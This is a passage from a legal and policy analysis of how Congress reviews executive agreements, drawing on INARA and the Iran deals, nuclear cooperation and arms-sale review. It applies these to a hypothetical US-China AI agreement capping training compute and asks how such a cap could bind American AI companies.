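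The president must also send Congress a longer report every 180 days. After receiving credible information about a potentially significant breach, the president has 10 days to pass it to Congress and another 30 to decide whether the breach is material. These duties apply to non-binding deals too, because the act treats a failure to perform a non-binding commitment like a breach of a binding one.

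If the president fails to certify, or reports a material breach that Iran has not cured, Congress can use a procedure called *snapback*. For the next 60 days, the majority or minority leader in either house can introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The act fixes the bill's title and wording, leaving a blank for the names of the sanctions laws. If a committee does not report the bill within 10 working days, the bill goes to the floor anyway. The House can debate it for two hours and the Senate for ten, and senators cannot amend or filibuster it.

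The snapback bill therefore needs only a simple majority in the Senate, unlike the original disapproval, but the president can still veto it. The procedure is most useful when the president wants the sanctions back, or at least wouldn't oppose their return, but such a president could usually restore them without Congress.

Trump triggered the procedure in October 2017 by declining to certify Iran's compliance with Obama's deal, but he kept renewing the sanctions waivers, and Congress did not pass a bill to reimpose the sanctions. Jonas and Davidson conclude that a missing certification cannot by itself end a deal.

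### 2015: a Senate minority saves the Iran deal

Some senators wanted a stricter law. In April 2015 Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed treating any nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty, and the Senate rejected his amendment 57 to 39. The Senate then passed INARA 98 to 1, with only Tom Cotton opposed, and the House passed it 400 to 25. Obama signed the act on May 22.

Supporters expected much from INARA. Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who was its main author, claimed that it "took power back from the president". But members who disliked the coming nuclear deal and members who wanted to protect it could both vote for a review that did not require Congress to approve it. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members expected INARA to block anything.

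On July 14, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent and accept strict limits on enrichment for 15 years. In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

The deal was a political commitment. According to Jonas and Davidson, none of the governments signed it, and its text described the steps as voluntary measures. Obama could carry out the US commitments with waivers and by canceling earlier executive orders. In their account, he chose a non-binding form because he knew the Senate would not approve a treaty, and opposition among prominent Democrats would have defeated an ordinary statute too.

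Congress received the documents on July 19 and had until September 17 to act. On September 10, the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 required. Four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans in the majority. Republican leaders tried again the following week and failed. The Senate never voted on the resolution itself, so Obama didn't have to use his veto.

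On September 11, the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. The vote had no legal effect, because under INARA only an enacted resolution counts.

Majorities in both houses had voted against Obama's position, and his 42 votes in the Senate were 25 fewer than he would have needed for a treaty. The review law still allowed the deal to go ahead, but the votes held under it had shown Iran and the other governments how little support the deal had in Congress.

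The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that several legal scholars thought the review had strengthened the deal's legal standing because Congress had implicitly consented by failing to reject it. This reading seems generous, since most members had voted against the deal, and the supposed consent did not stop Trump from leaving it.

The two parties also disagreed about whether Obama had sent Congress everything the act required. Iran and the IAEA had settled some inspection terms in separate documents, which the administration did not submit. On September 10 the House voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not complied with the act. His defenders could answer that the act defines an agreement as one that includes the United States, and these documents did not include it.

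Eugene Kontorovich, a law professor at George Mason University, found evidence for the broader reading in the act itself. INARA exempts an April 2015 joint statement by Iran and the European Union. Congress would not have needed that exemption if the act covered only documents the United States had joined. Jonas and Davidson find this suggestive but blame Congress for a poorly written definition. Either way, members of Congress had to judge an inspection system without seeing all its terms.

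### 2026: a license inside the review period

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and announced on June 14 that Washington and Tehran had agreed to end the war. The next day, senators of both parties insisted that Congress review the agreement, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026).

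The agreement was a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes its main terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed to negotiate a final nuclear deal within 60 days, unless both wanted longer. They would decide what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, which would at a minimum be diluted under IAEA supervision. During the talks, Iran would leave its nuclear program as it was and the United States would impose no new sanctions. The United States also promised to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately upon the signing".

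INARA forbids that kind of immediate relief. The sequence of events was as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sign the memorandum |
| June 18 | The White House sends the text to Congress |
| June 22 | The Treasury issues a license for Iranian oil sales |
| July 7 | The Treasury revokes the license after new fighting |
| July 8 | Trump reportedly says the memorandum "is over" |
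| July 18 | The 30-day review period would have ended |

The license, announced in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, allowed the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil and petrochemicals through August 21. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. After more attacks and American air strikes in July, OFAC withdrew the license, which had lasted about two weeks. The News International's *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran ‘is over’* (2026) reported Trump's remark the following day.

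The license began and ended within the 30-day review period. Even the short extension that let companies wind down their transactions ended on July 17, a day before the period did. If INARA applied to the memorandum, the license was never lawful.

### What Congress did not receive

In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Orde Kittrie compares the submission with the act's requirements. Kittrie is a law professor at Arizona State University and once led the State Department's work on nuclear law. The White House sent the three-page text less than a day after Trump signed it, faster than the act required. But Kittrie found no sign that it had sent the secretary of state's assessment or the president's certification, both due within five days. That deadline fell on June 22, the day the Treasury announced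 the license.

Some related documents also seem to have been missing. Vice President JD Vance spoke of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some written and some oral. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, reportedly mentioned a side letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites. INARA's definition of an agreement includes side agreements and understandings, so Congress should have received the letter and any written record of the gentlemen's agreements.

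The certification would have been awkward for Trump to sign. He would have had to state that the memorandum provided an adequate framework for keeping Iran's permitted nuclear activities peaceful, although it contained almost nothing about inspections. Kittrie suggests that Trump could have presented the memorandum as a step toward a final agreement that would meet that standard.

Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, made the same complaint in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026). They disagree about Iran policy but agree that the administration had to follow the act or explain why it did not apply. The administration did neither. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had written an opinion on the question, and Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could lift the sanctions temporarily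 without Congress, according to Semafor. The administration did not publish the opinion and apparently did not show it to Congress.

### Was the license legal?

Jack Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor who ran the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush. On June 17, before the Treasury acted, he argued in *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* (Executive Functions) that INARA prohibited the promised waivers. Because the official opinion is secret, his article is also one of the best guides to what the administration's lawyers might have argued.

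Trump's lawyers could have argued that the memorandum postponed the nuclear questions and so was not yet an agreement about Iran's nuclear program. The Congressional Research Service considers this "agreement to agree" argument plausible for some deals. Goldsmith answers that Iran promised, with immediate effect, not to acquire nuclear weapons and to keep its program as it was. Trump had boasted that Iran had agreed never to have a nuclear weapon, which would have made it hard for his lawyers to argue that the deal was not about the nuclear program.

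Goldsmith thinks the executive branch's best argument may be that Congress wrote INARA only for Obama's deal. Some provisions name the diplomacy of 2013 to 2015, but the main duties fall on "the President" and apply to any agreement that fits the definition, and the act has no expiry date. The administration had also treated it as current law. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group critical of the memorandum, Secretary of State Marco Rubio referred to INARA in May 2025 when he affirmed that Congress would have a role in reviewing a deal.

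A president might also claim that the freeze starts only when Congress receives the agreement, so a president who never sends it can waive sanctions at once. The Congressional Research Service comes close to accepting this, concluding that if the administration decides INARA does not require submission, it can waive sanctions without waiting. Goldsmith disagrees, because the act bars relief during the period allowed for sending the agreement, whether or not the president sends it. His reading fits the text better, and under the other reading a president could escape the freeze by violating the duty to submit.

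That dispute mattered less in June, because Trump did send the text. But his submission was incomplete, and on a strict reading, the 30 days might not begin until Congress has all the required documents. The freeze would then have lasted until Trump supplied them.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a very broad view of the president's exclusive power over diplomacy and might have argued that Congress cannot interrupt a negotiation by delaying what the president has promised. Goldsmith knows of no Supreme Court decision that goes that far. The power to waive statutory sanctions comes from Congress, and Congress can normally attach conditions to a power it grants.

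The administration could also have argued, more narrowly, that the license relaxed only the president's own restrictions and left the sanctions Congress had imposed in place. INARA freezes relief from "statutory sanctions" but does not define the term. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains that OFAC issued the license under emergency economic powers, which presidents use to impose and relax their own sanctions. Other penalties for trading in Iranian oil come from specific statutes. The secretary of state can waive those penalties, but there was no public sign that Rubio had done so.

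Kittrie and Miad Maleki, a former Treasury official, answer this in FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026). INARA also forbids the president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions. They contend that the administration was refraining from applying at least two sanctions laws that it had not formally suspended.

This is a better defense than most of the others, but it would have made the license worth less to Iran. Kittrie and Maleki estimated that the license freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 billion to $9 billion. Just Security found that foreign companies still risked statutory penalties and that the license did not authorize dealings with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which plays a large part in Iran's oil industry, so companies had good reason to be cautious. If the administration privately assured buyers that they were safe,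 it was probably refraining from applying the sanctions. Without that assurance, it had delivered only part of what it promised Iran.

### Why nobody stopped it

INARA does not guarantee a vote. A member has to introduce a resolution of disapproval, as Responsible Statecraft notes, and majority leaders largely control whether it reaches the floor. Republicans held both houses in June 2026. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he expected "some sort of vote" on a deal but did not know what form it would take, according to PBS's *In rare rebuke, Senate votes to limit Trump’s war powers in Iran*.

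Three senior House Democrats, Meeks, Smith and Himes, wrote to Rubio asking when the administration would comply with INARA. Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, called for a review on the day the Treasury issued the license (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin Calls For Congressional Review Of Trump Administration’s Deal With Iran*, 2026).

On June 23, the Senate adopted a symbolic House-passed resolution to rein in Trump's use of force against Iran. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) describes it as the first such measure to pass both houses. A resolution of disapproval under INARA would have had legal force, but Trump could have vetoed it. Congress appears not to have voted on one, either before the memorandum collapsed or since. In September the House voted for a third time to limit Trump's power to strike Iran, but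 that vote also concerned the war, not the memorandum.

Even if Democrats win majorities in both houses in the November elections, they will be unable to end a filibuster on their own or come close to overriding a veto, according to Anderson (2026) in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*.

There appears to have been no lawsuit over the license either. Goldsmith had predicted that one would probably fail because he doubted that anyone had the right to sue. Members of Congress rarely have that right over a president's failure to follow a statute, and INARA does not authorize them to sue. A company that competed with Iranian oil sellers might have lost money, but it would have had to prove that the license caused the loss. Goldsmith thought a contract dispute was more promising. If a buyer refused to pay for Iranian oil, arguing that the license was illegal, a court might have to decide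 whether INARA applied.

Jonas and Davidson warned in 2022, when Biden was president, that Congress would have "virtually no recourse" if a president decided that a deal with Iran was not an agreement under the act. They expected a court to dismiss a suit by members of Congress, possibly as a political question.

The freeze also mattered much less to Obama's deal than to Trump's. Under Obama's deal, Iran had to dismantle much of its nuclear equipment before it received sanctions relief, and inspectors did not confirm that it had done so until January 2016, four months after the review ended. The freeze therefore did not delay relief. Trump had promised relief on signing, so obeying INARA would have meant breaking that promise. This was the first time the freeze had conflicted with a president's plans, and the administration issued the license anyway.

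### Is the act worth keeping?

Tess Bridgeman, a White House lawyer under Obama, agrees with Goldsmith and Kittrie that INARA covered the memorandum. But in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, she concludes that Congress should repeal the act, or at least permit sanctions relief during the review. She argues that the act left Trump to choose between ignoring the law and withholding relief for about 35 days, which could have restarted a war.

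Bridgeman's case is strongest for ceasefires, where each government may need to see the other act at once, and weaker for slower bargains like Obama's. A president who knows the law can also schedule promises around it, such as by agreeing to start sanctions relief 40 days after signing. Trump's negotiators promised immediate relief although the act had been in force for 11 years. Permitting relief during the review, as Bridgeman suggests, would save emergency deals but remove the only part of INARA that forces a president to wait.

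Jonas and Davidson object to INARA from the other direction. They think an agreement as important as Obama's should have been a treaty, or at least a binding executive agreement. In their view, the act made things worse by giving a political commitment the look of serious congressional review without the votes a treaty requires. They think this would give future presidents even less reason to go to the Senate. They propose changes, such as a longer review period during any recess and a definition that covers rejoining an old deal, but they doubt that better wording would make Congress more assertive.

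It is hard to show that INARA discouraged a treaty, since by Jonas and Davidson's own account Obama had already ruled one out. Without the act, he would probably have made the same deal and begun waiving sanctions whenever its terms allowed. Even Jonas and Davidson describe the case for INARA, which rests mainly on this point, as "succinct and logical". The act gave Congress documents and a period for hearings that it had no other legal right to demand.

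Former Senate staff members Lester Munson and Jamil Jaffer argue that the review gave Congress "a real vote" and let Americans see how bad the deal was. They overstate the first point, since the Senate never reached a final vote. But every senator took a public position on whether to proceed, and opponents could campaign on the result. Disclosure also worked reasonably well in 2015, except for the inspection documents. In 2026 Congress received three pages and no assessment, though it could at least cite a specific legal duty that the administration had not met.

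Kittrie and Maleki give a different reason for involving Congress, which is that it would make a deal more durable. A final deal with Iran would need changes to the sanctions laws, and members are more likely to pass those changes if they have taken part from the beginning. Foreign governments and companies would then have more reason to rely on the relief. INARA can start that process, but it doesn't guarantee the votes to change the laws. Obama's deal went through the full review without winning a majority in either house, and it depended on waivers that the next president could stop renewing.

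## What a review law for an AI deal with China would need

INARA gave Congress some control because it could hold back the relief Iran wanted from sanctions that Congress had enacted. If the United States promised China that it would limit its own AI developers, there might be no sanctions to lift. A freeze during review would then delay little except the limit itself.

Delaying the limit could do harm. INARA's freeze kept pressure on Iran while Congress read the deal, but a freeze on a training cap would let companies keep training, and some might rush to finish their largest runs before the cap took effect. On the trend that Scher and colleagues estimate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP delayed by 30 days would permit models that would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing, rising to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after 90 days. That loss is small compared with the effect of a ten-month delay, the time New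 START took, but Congress would gain little from it.

A review law would add little to Congress's leverage over a cap on private companies, because the president would probably need a statute to enforce the cap, and Congress could decline to pass it. Review is more useful for promises the president can keep without new legislation. The most valuable of these to China is probably access to advanced chips.

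### Who controls chip sales to China

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power to restrict exports of commercial goods that have military uses. The Commerce Department writes the rules and decides on licenses, in consultation with the Defense, State and Energy departments. Commerce's regulations, not the act, set the performance limits for chips sold to China, so the executive branch can loosen them without asking Congress. In January 2026 Commerce did this for Nvidia's H200 processor, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, and it issued the first licenses in May.

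INARA freezes relief from "statutory sanctions", and the dispute over the June oil license was partly about whether the president had relaxed only his own restrictions. Nearly all the limits on AI chips are executive restrictions of that kind, so a law that copied INARA's wording would miss most of them. To delay a chip concession, an AI review law would have to name export licenses and changes to the rules behind them.

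Chips may also provide less leverage than they seem to. Nvidia has said the H200 licenses attracted little interest, according to Roll Call, and reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Beijing would presumably ask for newer processors such as the B200, which the administration has tried to keep from reaching China through third countries. A president could also license chips months before signing an AI deal and deny that the two were connected.

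Several bills would limit the president's discretion over chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to a review law. Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and other adversary countries, and then wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the license by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 with support from both parties. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Pete Ricketts and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would require Commerce for 30 months to refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy. Neither bill appears to have become law.

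The two bills in the planned amendment to the defense bill had better prospects, but neither would give Congress a vote on a sale. Tom Cotton's bill would require location tracking and make exporters report diverted or tampered-with chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March. Ricketts's equipment bill would press allied countries to match American controls and apply US licensing rules to their companies if the countries refused. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against Cotton's bill, and the Dutch government objected to Ricketts's on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. As of September, the defense bill was stuck until after the elections.

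None of these four bills would require a president to submit an AI agreement itself to Congress, and the superintelligence ban from Sanders and Casar doesn't appear to either.

### Nuclear cooperation: a ban first, then a review

The Atomic Energy Act gives Congress leverage by starting with a prohibition. American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with it under section 123 of the act. A president who skips congressional review of the agreement therefore cannot deliver those exports. Even with an agreement in place, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license each export.

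Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, describe how the review works:

1. The president determines in writing that the agreement will promote the common defense and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it.
2. The president sends the text to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and consults them for at least 30 days. An unclassified assessment explains how the agreement meets nine conditions in the act, such as international inspections and an American veto over re-export.
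3. The full Congress then has 60 days. It also receives a classified annex to the assessment, and each house automatically has a resolution before it. The committees are supposed to hold hearings.
4. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, it loses control of it, and the resolution can go to the floor under expedited rules.
5. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect at the end of the 60 days unless Congress has enacted a disapproval. If the president has exempted the agreement from any condition, it takes effect only if Congress enacts an approval within the 60 days.

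The choice in the last step gives a president a reason to negotiate within the limits Congress has set. Kerr and Nikitin count every section 123 agreement now in force as non-exempt, although Congress passed special legislation for India. An AI law could work the same way. Its conditions might be that China accept an equal cap, that American intelligence could detect a forbidden training run, and that the deal include no chips above a stated level of performance. A deal that met these conditions would take effect unless Congress blocked it, and any other deal would need a vote in favor.

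Congress has already used nuclear cooperation law to control what China received under an agreement. In 1985 it approved a nuclear agreement with China by statute but barred export licenses until the president certified that China would use the exports only for peaceful purposes and reported on China's record on the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress also suspended the cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Bill Clinton issued the certification in January 1998, and the last review period ended that March, more than twelve years after Congress approved the agreement.

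Congress could approve an AI agreement but hold back chips until the intelligence agencies certified that China was observing the agreement's cap. Beijing would object that it was being asked to act first. It might be more willing to accept smaller deliveries, each following a successful inspection, than to wait for a single certification with no deadline.

### The Saudi agreement

A nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia is testing section 123. Trump announced the 30-year pact on July 22, 2026. It would let American companies build reactors in the kingdom and provides for a two-year joint study that could lead to uranium enrichment there. The technology that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

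The pact does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors investigate undeclared sites. Congress had tried to make that a requirement through the defense act for 2020, which bars the president from submitting the nuclear assessment for a country that isn't implementing the protocol. But the bar lifts 90 days after the president sends Congress a report defending the agreement, and the administration sent one in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

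The protocol is not among the nine conditions in section 123 either, so an agreement without it still takes effect if Congress does nothing, even though leading members of both parties had wanted stricter terms. Conditions in an AI law would become outdated much faster, because a compute threshold that looks strict in one year may be loose two years later. Congress would need to update them regularly or let a technical agency do so within set limits.

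| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 20–22 | Ministers of the two countries sign the agreement |
| August 24 | Trump sends it to Congress |
| September 16 | House Democrats introduce a resolution of disapproval |
| October 15 | Senators Merkley and Markey introduce one in the Senate |
| After November 29 | The Senate can vote |
| About December 13 | The review period ends |

The Senate dates come from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. They closely fit the statute, under which a resolution taken from committee on day 45 has about two weeks left for a vote. Ninety days before December 13 is September 14, so Congress's August break apparently did not count. Section 123 excludes days when either house has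 formally adjourned for more than three days, but INARA's review period has no such exclusion.

The section 123 count also starts again in the next Congress if the current one adjourns for the last time before the count ends. Had that happened to the Saudi agreement, the Democratic majorities that arrive in January 2027 would have reviewed it. A president who expected their party to lose seats would have a reason to submit an AI deal well before the election.

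On December 1, Merkley and Markey said they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) considered the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans still controlled. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) notes that Trump could veto it if it did pass. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect later in December. It added that the next Congress could still hamper it through legislation, oversight and the budget.

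The sponsors mainly wanted senators to go on record, and the procedure does that well, but it has been less successful at producing scrutiny. In an issue brief of November 30, the Arms Control Association complains that Congress held no public hearings, although the Atomic Energy Act calls for committee hearings. The association opposes the deal, but anyone can check whether hearings were held. Even a statute that brings a resolution to the floor automatically can't make members study the agreement.

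Congress also may not have been reviewing the whole bargain. The day after announcing the pact, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The pact's text contains no such condition. If a president added a similar demand to an AI deal, members of Congress would not know whether to judge the document or the president's description of it.

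### Arms sales: reviewing the delivery

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a proposed sale triggers the review, whether or not the two governments have made any wider agreement. For sales above certain values, the executive branch must notify Congress and then wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for sales to NATO members and a few other partners. Congress can block the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

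A single senator can force the Senate to take a position on an arms sale by moving to take a resolution of disapproval away from the Foreign Relations Committee. Bernie Sanders did so on April 15, 2026, against the sale of $151 million in bombs to Israel, and he offered a second resolution against $295 million in bulldozers. Congress can also pass an ordinary law stopping a sale at any time before delivery, so Sanders slightly overstated the case when he called such resolutions "the only formal mechanism Congress has to block an arms sale", according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of the Proposed Foreign Military Sale* (2026).

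Congress has never stopped a sale by enacting one of these resolutions. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency, as the act allows, to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion in arms for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both houses passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Members have had more influence through an informal custom: the State Department consults committee leaders before it sends the formal notice. This works only if the administration is willing to wait for them.

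The AI OVERWATCH Act follows the arms sales model, so its 30-day review would probably have the same weakness. A president determined to sell chips to China could veto any disapproval. But Congress would learn of each proposed license before the chips left, and it would not have to prove that the license was part of a deal.

### What should start the review, and what it should hold up

A law that covered every "agreement on AI" would delay harmless arrangements, such as a hotline or a meeting of safety experts. A president could still avoid it by making an important promise aloud, as Trump apparently did in Shenzhen, and saying that there was no agreement to submit.

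A review law would be safer if the review were triggered by the actions that carry out a deal. These might include licensing chips above a stated performance level for export to China, giving Chinese officials access to American data centers or code, and spending money on a joint inspection body. The president could still negotiate and sign any deal. But Congress would otherwise see the deal only in pieces, so the first notice should include the full text, any side letters and a written summary of oral promises.

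The law should delay concessions to China without delaying the limits the United States places on itself. For example, the president could order federal laboratories on the day of signing to observe a cap, while chip licenses and inspectors' visits waited for the review to end. China might delay its own limits until the chips arrived. Negotiators who knew the law could plan for that by choosing early steps that each government would take without a concession in return.

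Some deals might be too urgent to wait for review, such as one made after a dangerous AI system had escaped its developer's control. An open-ended emergency exception would invite presidents to use it as Trump used the one in the arms sales act in 2019. Congress could instead let emergency measures begin at once and expire after 30 days unless it approved them.

The Constitution is less of an obstacle to conditions on licenses and money than to rules about how the president negotiates. The Congressional Research Service cites the recent example of a 2023 law approving a trade agreement with Taiwan, which required daily briefings for Congress during later negotiations and gave a congressional advisory group a place in the American delegation. Joe Biden signed the law but wrote that he would treat such requirements as non-binding where they intruded on his power to negotiate. A future president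 could say the same about an AI law that required the president to show Congress draft texts. That argument would be much weaker against a rule barring Commerce from issuing a license before day 90, because the power to license exports comes from Congress.

### Does silence mean consent?

The most important choice is what happens to a deal if Congress does nothing. The table shows how many senators would have to cross party lines for a deal to survive under each rule, if every senator voted and each party otherwise stayed united.

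| Rule | Support the deal needs | Democratic caucus votes Trump would need in 2027 | Republican votes a Democratic president would need in the same Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless Congress disapproves over a veto | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 0 | 0 |
| Needs approval, with no filibuster | 50 senators and the vice president, plus 218 representatives | 6 | 0 |
| Needs approval, with a filibuster | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 16 | 4 |

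Under either approval rule, Trump would also need Democratic votes in the House, where Democrats take the majority in January.

Banning the filibuster has opposite effects under the two rules. If a deal takes effect unless Congress disapproves it, a ban helps opponents, because a simple majority in each house can pass a disapproval and force the president to veto it. Had INARA banned filibusters in 2015, the 58 senators who voted to end debate could have passed their resolution. Barack Obama's 42 supporters could still have sustained his veto, so opponents would have gained little beyond publicity. If a deal needs Congress's approval, a ban helps the president by lowering the number of senators required from 60 to 50 plus the vice president.

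The section 123 approach seems the best compromise for AI. Congress would have to approve any deal that allowed China chips above a certain level or lacked a way to verify China's cap. Other deals would take effect after a delay unless Congress voted to block them. This would spare Congress from voting on every chip license but still limit what a determined president could do alone. Filibusters should not apply to either vote. Otherwise, 41 senators could defeat a deal that majorities of both houses supported, which would make approval almost as hard to get as it is for a treaty.

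A review bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Trump has little reason to sign a bill that gives Democrats a say over chip sales he has already been willing to make alone. The bill's best chance would be as part of the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress might also pass it before the next president is elected, when neither party knows whose deals it would restrain.

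### Secret terms and lawsuits

An AI deal would need some secrecy. Its annexes might list data centers that train military models, or describe how American intelligence would detect a hidden cluster of chips. Section 123 handles this by requiring a public assessment and a classified annex. The Saudi agreement also came with two confidential side letters, one of which reportedly covers the preference for American nuclear suppliers. The Arms Control Association wants both letters published. Commercial terms seem a poor reason for secrecy, though the letters may also contain details about enrichment.

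An AI review law could allow classified annexes on intelligence and military sites but require the president to publish every term that affects private companies, because developers can't follow a training limit they aren't allowed to read. The law should also give members of Congress with security clearances, and a few of their staff, enough time to study the annexes and question the agencies that wrote them.

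If a president ignored the review law, someone would need the right to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies, exempts foreign affairs functions from some of its main requirements and does not cover the president's own actions, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The export control act also shields most licensing decisions from such suits. Congress could write a right to sue into the review law, but a plaintiff in federal court would still have to show a concrete injury. A developer whose code the government was about to show to Chinese inspectors could probably do that. An American AI company that objected to a Chinese rival buying better chips would have more trouble proving what the sale had cost it. Congress could authorize the House or Senate to sue as a body, though a judge might still call the dispute political.

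Congress could rely less on lawsuits by making any license void if Commerce issued it before the review ended. A chipmaker that shipped under a void license would risk penalties from a later administration. Nvidia and its banks would have their own reasons to check that Congress had received the documents and the waiting period was over.

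## Turning a promise to China into law for American AI companies

An American AI developer would have to comply with a deal with China only if American law required it to, because the developer would not be a party to the deal. Whether American law would require compliance depends less on the form of agreement the president chose than on the agreement's wording and the laws Congress has passed.

Suppose the United States has promised China to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft, and an American company then begins a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That run would use about as much compute as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, according to Scher and colleagues, and would take about 58 days on 1,000 H100 chips at realistic efficiency. The table shows who could stop it if no other statute applied.

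| How the United States adopted the cap | Who could stop the run | What the company would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that is not self-executing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Self-executing treaty | The attorney general, through a court order | Contempt of court if it defied the order |
| Statute capping training | The agency Congress chose, and the Justice Department | Whatever fines and prison terms Congress set |
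| Sole executive agreement | Probably nobody | Probably nothing |
| Political commitment | Nobody | Nothing |

### The run under a treaty

Courts decide whether a treaty provision is self-executing mainly by reading its text. The cap in MIRI's draft would probably not be self-executing, because the duties fall on governments. Each country must prevent forbidden training in its jurisdiction and pass any statutes it needs to punish violators, and a court would probably read those duties as a promise to legislate.

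The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court also rejected George W. Bush's attempt to enforce an international judgment by presidential directive. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. A 1963 treaty required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they never did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. The UN Charter, a treaty to which the Senate had consented, provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions.

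The Supreme Court held, six to three, that those words committed the United States to future action by its political branches and did not direct American courts to act. Everyone in the case agreed that the United States had an obligation under international law, but Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The Court also held that only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. A president who had ratified such a cap therefore could not rely on the treaty to order the company to stop.

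Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that treaties seldom specify whether they are self-executing, because countries differ in how they give treaties domestic effect. China's negotiators would have little reason to care how American courts enforce a cap. The Senate could declare whether a treaty is self-executing, but in recent decades it has mostly used such declarations to keep treaties from being self-executing.

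If the treaty did bind companies directly, for example with a rule that "no person" may exceed the cap, the attorney general could probably ask a court to halt the run. The Supreme Court allowed a similar federal suit in 1925 to stop Chicago from diverting too much water from Lake Michigan. The Court cited treaty obligations to Canada among its reasons and held that the attorney general needed no statute to sue. But American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so prosecutors could not charge anyone.

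A threshold that changes after ratification is even harder to enforce. Years after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, the parties made decisions about exemptions for a pesticide. In 2006 a federal appeals court treated those decisions as political commitments that American courts could not enforce, partly to avoid the constitutional problem of letting an international body make American law. If the technical body in MIRI's draft lowered the cap in an emergency, an American developer could probably ignore the new cap until Congress or an American agency adopted it.

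### The run under a statute or a presidential promise

In the statute approving the agreement, Congress could require permits for large training runs, put the Commerce Department in charge of them, and set penalties. If a company began a run without a permit, Commerce could order it to stop, and the Justice Department could seek an injunction or prosecute.

The company's best defense would probably be the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. A flat limit on computation is easier to defend than a license because officials do not have to judge content. MIRI's draft has both a flat limit and a license, since runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need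 approval. Congress would be wise to give that approval process clear standards, short deadlines and a quick route to court.

A political commitment would not let a court stop the training run, and a sole executive agreement probably would not either. The president would therefore need a statute already in force that covered the run.

### Export controls and the June 2026 order

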